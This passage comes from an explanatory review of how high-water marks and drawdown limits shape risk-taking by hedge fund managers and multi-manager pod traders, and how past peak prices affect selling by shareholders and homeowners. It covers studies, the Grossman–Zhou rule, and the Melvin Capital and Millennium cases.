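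In most theoretical models, managers change risk by borrowing more or less. Andrews and Gadgil found no significant difference in leverage between funds above and below their high-water marks. In the worst-performing fifth, leverage rose more than in other funds by about 0.1 times net assets, but average leverage in the sample was five times net assets. Managers below the mark were more likely to change the types of assets they held. They also traded less than managers above the mark, which may mean they had bought assets that are expensive to sell.

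### Studies of commercial databases

Most other researchers have used commercial databases, to which managers report voluntarily. Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2000) published one of the first such studies, *Careers and Survival*, which is often cited as evidence that managers ignore the mark. They studied hedge funds and commodity trading advisors, who trade futures for clients, between 1989 and 1998. They checked whether each fund was above or below its mark in June, and then whether its volatility rose by more or less than the median fund's in the second half of the year.

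Volatility rose by more than the median in 51.1% of cases among funds below the mark and 49.4% among funds above it. The difference was significant in only one of the ten years, 1990. When Brown and his co-authors compared funds that had lagged the median return with funds that had beaten it, the figures were 52.5% and 47.5%, a statistically significant difference. They concluded that managers care about their rank, and that the fear of losing their careers outweighs the temptation to take more risk to earn a fee.

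The result for the mark is only weak evidence that being below it has no effect, though, because the difference has the same sign as in later studies and its t-value of 1.72 is just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Chakraborty and Ray even cite the study as evidence that funds below their marks in June tend to be more volatile afterwards.

Chakraborty and Ray found larger differences in their own data. Over the next six months, the volatility of monthly returns was 1.6% higher for funds 10% below the mark than for funds at the mark. Returns over the same period were up to 2.8% lower, and the funds were twice as likely to close. One more percentage point of volatility was associated with 1.6% more expected return for funds within 10% of the mark, but only 0.6% more for funds further below. In *The Downside of High Water Marks*, Ray (2015) again found higher volatility, lower Sharpe ratios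 and more closures as funds fell below the mark.

Chakraborty and Ray attribute the lower returns to reduced effort, including less spending on talented staff. Another possible explanation is that less skilled managers are more likely to fall below the mark and would probably earn lower returns afterwards under any contract.

Holland, Kazemi and Li (2010), in *Compensation Options, Managerial Incentives, and Risk Taking in Hedge Funds*, also found that managers below their high-water marks tended to increase risk. Their sample covers dollar-based funds from 1994 to 2008.

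A high-water mark can still make a manager more cautious than he would be without one. Aragon and Nanda (2012), in *Tournament behavior in hedge funds*, found that managers were less likely to raise risk after poor results if their performance fee depended on a high-water mark. Without a mark, a manager who ends the year with a loss can start earning fees again in January, so a failed gamble in the autumn does little to reduce his later fees. This finding is compatible with that of Andrews and Gadgil because they compared funds above and below the mark, not funds with different contracts.

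Aragon and Nanda also found less risk-shifting when a fund was in little immediate danger of closing. Cai, Jiang and Molyboga seem to have found the opposite in *Risk-taking behavior of Commodity Trading Advisors*, which studied 1,994 funds. Managers below the mark tended to raise risk between 1994 and 2008, when generally fewer than 10% of these funds closed each year. That tendency disappeared between 2009 and 2014, when closures were much more common and reached 20% in 2014.

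The two results may concern different dangers. A manager whose own fund is about to close has little future income from it to protect. When funds are closing across the industry, a manager has less chance of raising money for a new fund, so he has more reason to protect his current one.

Cai and colleagues also found that managers who rely on their own judgement raised risk much more after losses than managers who follow algorithms, but only in the good years. The researchers estimate that risk-shifting earned managers an extra 0.25% a year in fees and cost investors 4.5% a year.

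Jackwerth found the least change in risk. He pooled about 721,000 monthly returns between 1994 and 2018 from 12,060 funds with a high-water mark and a 20% performance fee. He divided each fund's returns by its long-run volatility, so that a value of 1 meant normal risk for that fund. He then measured risk at different distances from the mark and in different months of the year.

Risk stayed close to 1 almost everywhere, including just below the mark. It rose noticeably only in funds far below the mark, mainly in October and to a lesser extent in May. Jackwerth suggests that these managers were gambling for resurrection before their accounts were audited. In a database that records audit dates, 62% of funds have a December date and 6% a June date, and auditors need time to check the returns that determine the manager's fee.

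Market conditions could also explain part of the October rise. During a crash, many funds fall far below their marks and all prices swing more widely. This happened in October 2008, near the height of the financial crisis. Dividing returns by a fund's long-run volatility doesn't remove the effect of these wider swings.

### Why the results differ

Comparing the volatility of funds near the mark with that of funds far from it is misleading, because a volatile fund is more likely to end up far from its mark even if its manager never changes anything. Clare and Motson (2009), in *Locking in the Profits or Putting It All on Black?*, sorted 4,990 funds into twelve groups by their distance from the mark and found that volatility was lowest near the mark and higher on both sides. This pattern could suggest that managers took more risk after both gains and losses, but to test that, researchers have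 to compare each fund with its own past.

That comparison has another problem, because a fund with an unusually turbulent first half of the year will probably be calmer in the second. In Andrews and Gadgil's sample, each extra percentage point of volatility in the first half went with a change in volatility between the halves that was almost half a point lower. Funds that lose money tend to have had turbulent months, so this effect can hide a deliberate increase in risk. Andrews and Gadgil corrected for it. Brown and colleagues counted funds without making this correction, which may be one reason they found so little.

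Performance fees create the opposite bias, because they make returns after fees swing less above the mark than below it, even if the portfolio is the same. Above the mark, a 20% fee reduces a 5% gain to 4% for investors, and if the fund then loses money, part of the fee that has built up but not yet been paid goes back to them. Below the mark, investors receive the full gain or loss. Clare and Motson, Cai and colleagues, and Andrews and Gadgil all used returns before fees. Jackwerth used returns after fees, which should have made funds below the mark look riskier, so this bias can't explain why he found so little change.

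Risk can also rise without any decision by the manager. Suppose a fund has 100 of investors' money, borrows another 100 and invests all 200. If it loses 20, it has 180 in assets and 80 of investors' money, so its leverage has risen from 2 to 2.25. Brown and his co-authors tested whether this could explain the changes in volatility they saw and concluded that it could not.

Commercial databases have further weaknesses because managers choose what to report. Aragon and Nanda, in a separate paper on reporting delays, point out that managers may hold back bad returns to keep attracting new investors. Some managers also smooth their returns. If they own assets that rarely trade, they can use their discretion in valuing them to spread a loss over several months, which makes the fund look less volatile than it is. Managers have less reason to do this in a confidential filing, and Andrews and Gadgil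 adjusted for signs of it.

The most serious problem is that failing funds disappear from the data. Cai and colleagues note that managers who are closing a fund often do not report its last months, which are probably its most volatile. Brown and his co-authors included only funds with a complete record for the calendar year. Andrews and Gadgil also dropped fund-years with missing monthly returns, so even their sample leaves out a fund that closed in the autumn, whether its manager had gambled or sharply cut risk over the summer. Researchers therefore know least about the managers closest to dismissal, for whom the theories make their most striking predictions.

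### How the models compare with the evidence

The evidence counts most clearly against models in which a manager is paid once, on a fixed date. In Hodder and Jackwerth's one-year model, managers take much more risk just below the mark as the year ends, then cut it once they have secured a fee. Jackwerth found neither pattern. His results are closer to those of a five-year version, in which managers gamble only when the fund has lost a great deal. That version also predicts that managers become cautious just before dismissal, which does not appear in his data, possibly because reports from failing funds are missing. The near-constant risk in his data also resembles the constant share in risky assets in the Panageas–Westerfield model.

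The evidence is weaker for the cautious manager in Drechsler's main example, who cuts his risky share by almost a third after a 20% loss. In a fund with monthly volatility of 4%, that cut would reduce volatility to about 2.8%. None of these researchers found an average reduction close to that size. Cai and colleagues found the clearest hint of caution when they divided their funds into ten groups by distance from the mark. Risk rose by more than the median in four of the five lowest groups, but not in the group furthest below the mark. Andrews and Gadgil did not find the fall in borrowing after losses that *The Economics of Hedge Funds* predicts.

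Theory is better at predicting which managers respond most. Andrews and Gadgil found a stronger response in funds that investors could leave quickly, as Drechsler's model implies. The results for managers with their own money in the fund also fit the theory, since a further loss costs them more.

Andrews and Gadgil found that managers with a few large investors took more risk, which is harder to explain. Such investors should be able to enforce a strict dismissal rule, and in Drechsler's model a strict rule makes a manager cautious. Perhaps these managers did not expect caution to save them, because a manager who reduces risk may still lose investors if they leave whenever a fund lags behind its rivals.

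Researchers also disagree about how risk changes as a fund falls further below its high-water mark. Chakraborty and Ray found the steepest increase close to the mark, while Jackwerth found an increase only far below it. Andrews and Gadgil can't settle the question because they recorded only whether a fund was above or below its mark, so a fund 1% below counts the same as one 30% below. The evidence supports a small average increase in risk among funds that survive the year, but it can't show whether managers who are about to lose their funds usually take more risk or less.

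### Closing, restarting and resetting the mark

A manager far below the mark can close the fund, raise new money or ask investors to lower the mark instead of earning back the loss. Brown and his co-authors found that funds with losses over one or two years were more likely to close, and suggested that some managers shut down when they saw no reasonable chance of getting back to the mark.

Closing a fund frees its manager from the old mark, but this helps only if the manager can raise money again. Few seem to have done so in the early 1990s. Brown and his co-authors followed 715 managers of offshore hedge funds from 1989 to 1995. Before the final year, 278 of them had disappeared from the directory the study used, and the researchers found only five cases of a manager returning. Some may have found work that the directory didn't cover, but the figures suggest that managers usually did poorly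 after leaving. This would help to explain why managers did not gamble more.

A fund below its mark can earn performance fees without closing by raising money from new investors, because their money comes in with a new mark. Chakraborty and Ray describe a fund at a large investment bank that was reportedly more than 30% below its mark in August 2007. Its employees were considering leaving because they saw little chance of bonuses, and investors were considering withdrawing because the employees might leave. The fund then offered new investors a 10% performance fee with no management fee. The new money reassured existing investors and kept the fund open, but the fund still lost 38% that year.

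Melvin Capital, a hedge fund run by Gabe Plotkin, tried to persuade its investors to give up their old high-water mark. In January 2021 it lost heavily on bets against GameStop and other companies after small investors, many of them organised on Reddit, drove up the share prices. According to Fortune's *Hedge fund Melvin Capital to liquidate funds after huge losses* (2022), the fund lost 39% in 2021 and more than 23% in the first four months of 2022. By then, an investor who had started 2021 with $100 had about $47 left, and the fund needed to gain about 113% to get back to $100.

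In April 2022 Plotkin proposed shrinking the fund from $8.7 billion to about $5 billion and resuming performance fees for investors who stayed, even though they had not recovered their losses. Fortune reported that the plan would have allowed him to pay his 30 investment professionals without using his own money. A high-water mark can therefore cause problems even for a manager who doesn't want to gamble, because his staff can move to a fund that pays bonuses.

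Many investors were furious, though Axios' *Melvin Capital rethinks fees as "tone deaf" plan falls flat* (2022) treated the fund's troubles as a sign of problems built into how hedge funds are run. Patrick Ghali, whose firm selects hedge funds for clients, told FA Magazine that abolishing or resetting high-water marks was out of line with industry standards and could put off future investors. Plotkin withdrew the plan and apologised, writing, "I got this one wrong."

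The Wealth Advisor's *Melvin investors fume after Plotkin opts shutter his fund* describes a compromise the firm then discussed with its investors. Under a modified high-water mark, Melvin would have charged a much lower performance fee while earning back more than the original loss. This kind of arrangement keeps some money coming in to pay staff, which reduces the pressure to take a large gamble. But if managers expect investors to agree to a reset, they have less to fear from losing money in the first place, much as they would if they had a good outside payoff.

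Melvin and its investors did not reach an agreement. In May 2022 Plotkin announced that he would close the funds and return the remaining money. He told investors that he needed to "step away from managing external capital", according to Bloomberg's *Gabe Plotkin's Melvin Capital to wind down funds after losses*.

Plotkin gave up the chance to earn back the losses when he closed the fund, but his investors also lost the protection of their old high-water marks. An investor with 47 left from an original 100 would have owed Melvin no performance fee until the money had grown back to 100. At a new fund with a 20% performance fee, the same recovery would cost about 10.6 in fees.

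## Drawdown limits: the Grossman-Zhou rule and multi-manager hedge funds

A manager who breaches a drawdown limit can lose his capital or his job, whereas a high-water mark delays his pay after a loss. In theory, the best way to stay within a drawdown limit is to take less risk as the account falls and none at the limit. Multi-manager hedge funds, which divide their clients' money among many trading teams, impose a similar reduction in steps, typically cutting a trader's capital after a loss of 5% and dismissing him at 7% or 7.5%.

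### The Grossman–Zhou rule

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, considered an investor who wants long-run growth but never wants to lose more than a fixed percentage of his peak wealth. If M is the peak and λ is the share he insists on keeping, his floor is λM. With a peak of 100 and a λ of 0.8, the floor is 80. The floor rises with every new peak and never falls. They proved that the investor should hold risky assets in proportion to the cushion, the amount by which his wealth exceeds the floor.

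The rule is simplest for an investor with logarithmic utility, who in effect maximises the long-run growth rate of his wealth. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives it in one line:

risky share = growth-optimal multiple × (1 − λM/W),

where W is his present wealth. The growth-optimal multiple is the share of his wealth that he would put in the risky asset if he had no floor.

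To see where the multiple comes from, suppose that the asset has an expected return of μ and a volatility of σ, and that cash earns nothing. An investor with no floor who keeps a share f of his wealth in the asset grows richer in the long run at the rate

fμ − f²σ²/2.

The second term reflects how volatility reduces compound growth. An account that starts at 100, loses 10% and then gains 10% ends up at 99. The growth rate is highest when f equals μ/σ², the growth-optimal multiple. If the expected return is 4% a year and the volatility is 20%, the multiple is 1 and wealth grows by 2% a year.

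With a floor added, everything the asset earns or loses goes into or out of the cushion while the account is below its peak, because the floor stays fixed. If the investor always holds m times the cushion in the asset, the cushion then grows and shrinks exactly like an ordinary account with a share m in the asset and no floor. At the peak, the cushion is a fraction 1 − λ of his wealth, so a 1% gain on the cushion raises his wealth, and the peak with it, by (1 − λ)%. Over the long run, his wealth therefore grows at 1 − λ times the rate of the ordinary account. Since λ is fixed, he does best by choosing the m that makes the ordinary account grow fastest, which is again μ/σ².

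The table applies the rule to a peak of 100, a floor of 80 and a multiple of 1. The last two columns show how far the asset has to rise to bring the account back to its peak, and how long this takes on average if the expected return is 4% and the volatility is 20%.

| Wealth | Cushion | Share of wealth in the asset | Rise needed in the asset | Average time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | – | – |
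| 95 | 15 | 16% | 33% | 14 years |
| 90 | 10 | 11% | 100% | 35 years |
| 85 | 5 | 6% | 300% | 69 years |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | – | never |

With a multiple of 1, the investor trades only at new peaks. Below the peak, his holding in the asset and his cushion change by the same amount, so they stay equal. If the asset rises by 10% when the account stands at a peak of 100, his holding grows from 20 to 22 and his wealth to 102. The floor rises to 81.6 and the cushion to 20.4, so he has to sell 1.6 of the asset. If the asset falls by 10% instead, he is left with a holding of 18. The average of 20.4 and 18 is 19.2, less than the 20 he started with. This is an example of a result that Grossman and Zhou considered one of the more interesting effects of a moving floor. The investor can expect his risky holding to shrink when he is at the peak and to grow when he is close to the floor. They conjectured that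 if many investors followed the rule, their reluctance to take more risk at the peak would make it harder for the market to pass an all-time high.

Jakša Cvitanić and Ioannis Karatzas simplified the proof in 1995 and extended the rule to several risky assets.

### The cost of the floor

The drawdown limit protects the investor but slows the growth of his wealth. With a limit of 20%, his wealth grows at only a fifth of the unrestricted rate, or 0.4% a year in the example instead of 2%. Holding less of the asset explains only part of the slowdown. If he always kept 20% of his wealth in it, his wealth would still grow by about 0.7% a year, though he would have no guarantee against large losses.

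The floor holds an investor back most after a loss, because he holds less of the asset as he nears the floor and so gains less when its price rises. An investor with no floor and all his money in the asset takes about five years on average to get from 90 back to 100, compared with 35 years for an investor with the floor. A better asset shortens the wait, but even with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is high for an investment held over decades, an investor who has lost half of his cushion needs five and a half years on average to recover. An investor who reaches the floor is trapped there because, as Hsieh proves, he can be certain of respecting the limit only by holding none of the asset. Interest on cash could slowly lift the account off the floor, unless the floor rises at the same rate. The investor could also escape by resetting the peak, for instance by counting only the highest value of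 the past year, but that would give up the original guarantee.

### Gaps in prices and discrete trading

In the Grossman–Zhou model, the investor trades continuously and prices never jump, so he always has time to sell before he reaches the floor. Real markets close overnight, and prices can open far below the previous day's close. A sudden fall takes him below the floor if it is larger than 1 divided by his multiple. Suppose his wealth is at its peak of 100 and his floor is 80. With a multiple of 1, even a total collapse of the asset would leave him with 80. With a multiple of 5, he has all his wealth in the asset, and a sudden fall of 25% would leave him with 75.

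Trading costs make the condition slightly stricter. In Hsieh's discrete-time version, the worst possible loss plus the costs can't exceed the cushion. The investor has to know the worst possible loss in advance, because the guarantee fails if he underestimates it.

Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that the rule can also lose its long-run growth advantage when the investor trades only at set times. But Hsieh's version still depends on the cushion. He also compares the best strategy that is certain to stay within the drawdown limit with one that holds a fixed share of wealth in risky assets. Under the same limit, the fixed-share strategy never has a higher expected return, and if it earns money on average, its expected return is lower over any horizon of two or more periods.

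An investor who holds a fixed share of his wealth in a risky asset must keep it small enough to stay within his drawdown limit even if the worst loss happens every period. Suppose the asset can lose at most 10% a month, and he wants to be certain of staying within a 20% limit for a year. His fixed share can be at most about 18%. If he instead cuts his holding after each loss, he can safely start with much more.

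### Where caution does not help

The rule works because an investor who holds only cash is safe, which isn't true of someone who has to spend from her savings. Suppose a retiree has 90, a floor of 80, and spending of 5 a year, and that her cash earns 2%. If she takes no risk, she will fall below the floor in about three years. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Drawdown under Constant Consumption* (2015) derives the strategy that makes a breach least likely for such a person. If her peak is below a certain level, the best amount to hold in risky assets falls as her wealth rises, so she takes the most risk close to the floor. The same kind of limit can therefore make investors either cautious or bold near the floor, depending on whether holding cash would keep them above it.

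In Drechsler's model, a hedge-fund manager who would be left with nothing after dismissal invests in proportion to how far the fund's value is above the dismissal point. Grossman and Zhou's investor follows the same rule with his own floor, but with a different multiple.

In *Hedge and Mutual Funds' Fees and the Separation of Private Investments*, Guasoni and Wang (2018) find the same pattern in a manager's private account. A manager with a long horizon and fairly low risk aversion keeps all the fees he has earned in safe assets and invests a constant proportion of the rest. His accumulated fees act as a floor, which rises whenever the fund reaches a new peak. He keeps a constant share of the fund in risky assets, as in Guasoni and Obłój's model.

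### Limits at multi-manager firms

Multi-manager firms such as Millennium Management, Balyasny Asset Management and BlueCrest Capital Management give each team of traders, or pod, its own capital and loss limit. According to Bloomberg's *BlueCrest Millennium Pods Faced Quick Closure After Turmoil* (2024), firms often withdraw part of a trader's capital after a 5% loss and dismiss him after 7%.

According to The Wealth Advisor's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Millennium halves the capital of a manager with $1 billion once he is down $50 million, and usually dismisses him once he is down $75 million. Between 15% and 20% of its managers leave each year.

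Millennium's limits are a rough version of the Grossman–Zhou rule. The table compares them with a smooth rule that keeps the trader's capital in proportion to the amount he can still lose before he is fired.

| Loss so far | Left before dismissal | Capital under Millennium's limits | Capital in proportion to what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $75m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| $25m | $50m | $1,000m | $667m |
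| $50m | $25m | $500m | $333m |
| $60m | $15m | $500m | $200m |
| $75m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first loss and dismissal, a Millennium trader always has more capital than the smooth rule would give him, so a cautious trader would reduce his positions before the firm required it. If he first makes $40 million, he can then lose $75 million before dismissal if the firm measures losses from his peak, or $115 million if it measures them from his original capital. The published accounts express the limits as a share of allocated capital, which is consistent with either method.

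Limits of 5% and 7.5% are less strict than they look because these firms borrow heavily. HedgeCo.Net's *A Hedge Fund Drawdown Is Not a Credit Recalibration* (2026) cites figures from PivotalPath, a research firm, that put the ten largest multi-manager funds at about $2.2 trillion in gross assets on $360 billion of net capital at the end of 2025, a ratio of roughly six to one. If the traders' allocations add up to six times the clients' money, a 5% loss on every allocation would cost the clients 30%.

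Firms do not apply the limits mechanically. eFinancialCareers' *The ex-Citi & Goldman Sachs traders…* describes two senior Millennium managers, Pratik Madhvani and Glen Scheinberg, whose pods reportedly lost $900 million in three months. Both kept their jobs, probably because they had made billions for the firm in earlier years. Another Millennium trader, reportedly recruited with a potential payout of more than $50 million, had his capital cut without reaching any limit. Hedgeweek reports that the firm reduced his allocation from $2 billion to $1.5 billion as his results slipped from their initial peak.

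### Millennium's withdrawal from two outside managers

Millennium also gives capital to independent hedge funds, and it can withdraw this money quickly if they perform badly. In autumn 2026 it withdrew over $1 billion from Troluce Capital Advisors and $500 million from Axebrook Capital after losses, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hedgeweek's *Millennium withdraws $1.5bn from external hedge funds following losses*. These amounts were "leveraged capital", which includes borrowed money.

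Hedgeweek mentions strict risk limits but gives no percentage for either fund's loss, so Millennium may have applied a fixed limit or lost confidence. The withdrawal was small for a firm with more than $95 billion and over 370 teams. It was probably much more serious for the two managers, although both expected to stay in business. An outside manager with other clients is better off after such a withdrawal than an employee who loses his only source of capital. In Drechsler's terms, the outside manager has a higher outside payoff and therefore less reason to be cautious.

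### What a trader does near the limit

A strict limit affects a trader long before he loses any money. Suppose his results follow a random walk with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would make him a good trader. If he runs a volatility of 10% of his capital, he will fall 5% below his peak after about four months on average. At a volatility of 5%, this takes just over two years, and at 2.5%, about 25 years. He can therefore protect his job by keeping his volatility low from the start, which is also what his employer wants.

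Even so, good traders will sometimes hit the limit through bad luck. *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (2017) calculates how far a drawdown should lower one's estimate of a strategy's Sharpe ratio, and warns that managers and investors tend to underestimate how long and deep a sound strategy's drawdowns can be. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) suggests measuring a drawdown in units of the strategy's annual volatility and reconsidering the strategy once the loss is worse than 90% of expected outcomes. By that standard, a uniform 5% limit is too strict for a volatile strategy and too lenient for a calm one.

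Halving a trader's capital gives the firm more time to tell bad luck from lack of skill. Suppose a trader with $1 billion, a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 5% has just lost $50 million. His chance of earning back the loss before reaching the $75 million limit is about 67% with his full capital and about 87% with half, because his average gains then have more time to outweigh his bad days. A trader with no skill has a one-in-three chance with either amount of capital.

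But the skilled trader now needs two years of average results to recover instead of one, and he may earn no bonus in that time. eFinancialCareers says that a Millennium trader who loses money one year has to make it back the next year before he can get a bonus, and in most cases has to cover his own salary as well. Headhunters told the website that this is standard at multi-manager firms. At a bank, a trader who loses $10 million usually doesn't have to make it back before he can earn a bonus the next year. The trader at a multi-manager firm has a personal high-water mark for his pay as well as a drawdown limit on his job.

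The two can give him opposite incentives. If he has lost $70 million, he can lose only another $5 million before he is dismissed. If he keeps trading $500 million, his chance of getting back to zero is about one in three. If he instead keeps his positions proportional to the loss he can still take, he will trade about $67 million at first and more as he recovers. But he will need about six years on average to get back to zero, and he will earn no bonus until then. Like the retiree with bills to pay, he gains nothing by avoiding risk. He might then prefer one large bet, particularly if he thinks another firm would hire him. Jeremy Ma, a trader who left Millennium after the $900 million loss, later found a job at another hedge fund, according to eFinancialCareers.

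Dismissal is also the same penalty whether the trader breaks the limit by $1 million or by $50 million. This gives him a reason to prefer trades that usually earn a little and occasionally lose a lot, such as selling insurance against a market crash. These trades will probably keep him within the limit this month, and the firm bears most of the loss if they go wrong. Firms try to prevent this by monitoring positions every day and limiting their size as well as the losses. News reports name many traders whom firms have stopped but contain little about their last trades, so it is unclear whether traders close to the limit are usually cautious or reckless.

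### Who gains from the limits

The investor in the Grossman–Zhou model accepts a slow recovery in exchange for a limit on losses. A multi-manager firm can avoid much of this delay by moving capital from the losing trader to another one. The losing trader then bears most of the harm, because he loses his bonus and perhaps his job.

Bloomberg reports PivotalPath's estimate that multi-manager funds have returned 9% a year since 1998 with much lower volatility than the S&P 500. That record can't show how much the loss limits contributed, because these firms also spread money over hundreds of teams and hedge against market movements. Stopping a trader after a loss improves a firm's returns only if the loss predicts further losses, because he lacks skill or his strategy has stopped working. If he was just unlucky, the firm loses a good trader.

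Dismissing a trader has a less obvious cost for clients, because his replacement doesn't have to earn back the old losses before receiving a bonus. Melvin's investors lost their old high-water marks in much the same way. If a trader has lost $75 million and his bonus is 20% of profits, the clients would pay him nothing for earning it back, but they would pay a new trader $15 million for making the same amount.

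Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Millennium Will Charge Fees Even When It Loses Money* describes terms under which clients pay Millennium about 1% of assets or 20% of gains, whichever is greater. The firm therefore still collects a fee in a year when many of its traders hit their limits.

### Selling at the same time

A drawdown limit that protects one firm can worsen losses for others that own the same assets. Suppose three traders hold the same share and must sell after it falls by 5%, 6% and 7% respectively, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. A 5% fall forces the first trader to sell, which takes the fall to 6% and forces the second to sell. That sale takes it to 7% and forces the third to sell, which leaves the price down 8%. Without the limits, it would have fallen only 5%.

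Chan, Getmansky and colleagues describe a "death spiral" in which forced sales reduce a hedge fund's capital, which forces more sales, most quickly when the fund's assets are hard to sell. They warn that if many funds with the same few lenders enter this spiral at the same time, the result could be a global financial crisis.

Multi-manager firms have often stopped several traders at about the same time. In August 2024, an interest-rate rise in Japan and worries about the US economy led investors to abandon the yen carry trade, in which they borrow cheaply in Japan to buy higher-yielding assets elsewhere. Bloomberg reported that Millennium, Balyasny and BlueCrest shut down the positions or teams of at least six traders. Bruno Schneller, who invests in hedge funds for clients, told Bloomberg that tight limits could lead to "a cascade of stop-outs" and add to market stress. In April 2025, when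 US tariffs caused another sell-off, Eisler Capital stopped one of its teams and ExodusPoint dismissed a manager, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds* (2025).

The withdrawals in autumn 2026 also came while other firms were cutting back. According to HedgeCo.Net, Walleye lost 5.9% in October and parted with much of its internal share-trading team, and Engineers Gate dismissed most of one team after losses in technology stocks. PivotalPath had found that multi-manager firms' positions increasingly overlapped. But funds can sell together even without drawdown limits. Arini, a credit fund that had lost more than 26% that year, reportedly sold debt with a face value of over $2 billion because its banks demanded more collateral.

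MFA, the hedge-fund industry's trade association, disputes that its members make markets less stable. Its paper *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability* (2025) argues that their overall effect is positive, and uses a 2009 model by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen to identify when forced sales become dangerous. In that model, sales lead to more sales when traders are already close to their funding limits, because each fall in prices leaves them less able to hold their positions. MFA has an obvious interest in reassuring people, but the events of August 2024 fit its view better than they fit the warnings of a spiral. Japanese shares lost $1.1 trillion in three trading days, yet markets had largely recovered by the end of the month, and Bloomberg reported that many multi-manager funds, including Millennium's, were on course for a profit.

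## Shareholders and homeowners: selling below the highest price seen

Fund managers and professional traders have fees or jobs that depend on a past peak. Private investors and homeowners usually don't, but many are reluctant to sell for less than the highest price they have seen. They keep a risky asset after it has fallen, and some buy more of it. This keeps their risk higher than if they sold, but it doesn't mean they are looking for more volatile investments.

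Economists have long known of a similar habit, the disposition effect, the tendency to sell assets that show a gain and keep those that show a loss. Economists usually measure the gain or loss from the purchase price. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested whether the peak price has a separate effect on selling.

### Share accounts and house sales

The data on shares come from Barclays Stockbroking, a British online broker, and cover about 8,800 accounts and 59,000 sales between 2012 and 2016. About 85% of the account holders were men, and their average age was 48. Half of the portfolios were worth less than about £10,000, and the typical investor held only three different shares. Barclays also recorded every login, so the researchers knew when investors looked at their accounts. For the main analysis, they kept only the days on which an investor sold at least one share, because on other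 days they could not tell whether the investor had decided to keep a share or was not paying attention.

For homes, the researchers took a random sample of sales from 1995 to 2019 from the Land Registry, which records house sales in England and Wales. The sample included about 2.4 million purchases of homes that later reached a peak above the purchase price. A house has no daily market price, so the researchers estimated each home's value every quarter from an index of local prices. These estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with the prices that sellers eventually received. But owners never saw the estimates, so the highest one may differ from the price an owner had in mind.

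### Separating the peak from the purchase price

If every new high counted as a peak, a steadily rising share would set a new peak every day, and its price could never be above the peak. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues therefore counted a share's highest price during the investor's ownership as a peak only if it remained the highest for at least a week. For homes, it had to remain the highest for at least nine months.

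Suppose an investor buys a share at 80, and it rises to 100, spends a month around 90 and then climbs to 103. The lasting peak is still 100, so the price is now 3 above it. If the price stays below 103 for the next week, 103 becomes the new lasting peak. A share above its lasting peak must therefore have set a new high within the past week.

A lasting peak can't be lower than the purchase price, which leaves three possibilities. An asset can be below both prices, above the purchase price but below the peak, or above both. The researchers estimated

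chance of a sale = a + b × (1 if above the purchase price) + c × (1 if above the peak),

where a is the chance of a sale when the asset is below both, b is the effect of passing the purchase price, and c is the additional effect of passing the peak. For shares, a was 11.4%, b was 5.7 percentage points and c was 9.1 points. The table shows what this means for shares, along with the equivalent figures for homes after adjustments for the type of home, its region and the length of ownership.

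| Present price | Chance of selling a share, on a day with at least one sale | Chance of selling a home in a given quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Below the purchase price and the peak | 11.4% | 0.75% |
| Above the purchase price, below the peak | 17.1% | 1.11% |
| Above both | 26.1% | 1.47% |

Investors were about 50% more likely to sell a share that was above only its purchase price than one that was below both its purchase price and the highest price seen. They were 130% more likely to sell a share that was above both prices than one that was below both. For homes, the increases were 48% and 96%, although the paper's introduction gives 40% instead of 48%.

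### How strong the evidence is

The result for homes depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the increases were only 13% and 55%. House prices also tend to peak at the same time across the country, so many homes pass their old peaks together, probably when the market is strong and more people are selling anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues compared each home with itself at other times and allowed for conditions in each quarter. In that comparison, passing the peak raised the chance of a sale by only 0.11 points, compared with 0.36 points in the table.

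The evidence on shares is stronger, but the 9.1 points overstate the jump at the peak, because investors also become more likely to sell as the price climbs further above it, by about 1.8 points for each 1%. When the researchers allowed for this, the jump was 4.1 points, slightly less than the 4.5 points at the purchase price. They then also controlled for gains since the previous day, week, month and quarter and since the start of the year. The effect of the peak fell to 3.1 points, so these gains explain only part of it. A gain since the previous day added 2.8 points, almost as much as passing the peak.

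Other explanations fit the evidence less well. An investor might sell part of a holding that has grown too large for the portfolio, but the result was almost the same when the researchers counted only sales of entire holdings. Homeowners with large mortgages may be unable to sell after a fall because the price would not repay the loan, but the peak had a stronger effect in regions and periods where owners had borrowed less. Tax can't explain the result for homes either, because British owners pay none on gains from their main home.

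For shares, older peaks had a larger effect. Passing a peak from the current month raised the chance of a sale by about 40%, and passing one at least five months old raised it by 55%. For homes, recent peaks mattered more.

### Belief in a rebound or regret

Owners might refuse to sell below the peak because they think the peak is the asset's true value and expect the price to return to it. Or they might regret not having sold at the peak, and avoid selling for less because that would make the mistake final. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested these explanations on the share data by looking at peaks that came before the investor bought the share, and at further purchases of shares that investors already owned.

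The test of earlier peaks used the highest price of the past year. Passing that high raised the chance of a sale by about 3 percentage points among investors who had owned the share on the day of the high, but made no measurable difference among those who bought later. Regret explains this well, because people can't regret failing to sell a share they did not own. A belief in a rebound explains it less well, because later buyers could easily have seen the 52-week high in newspapers or on financial websites and expected the price to return to it.

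The further purchases, however, fit an expected rebound better than regret about a missed sale. Investors were more likely to buy more of a share the further it had fallen below its peak, which regret would give them no reason to do. The effect was also about the same whether the peak came before or during ownership. It was small, at roughly 0.01 percentage points per login day for each 1% below the peak, so being 20% below the peak adds about 0.2 points to a chance that is otherwise well under 1%.

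Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues see strong support for belief in a rebound and weaker support for regret. They argue that investors may pay more attention to peaks they lived through, and so believe more strongly that prices will return to them. But they also found that investors respond to earlier peaks when buying more, so inattention can hardly explain why investors ignore those peaks when selling. It seems more likely that belief in a rebound leads some investors to buy more, while regret makes many others reluctant to sell.

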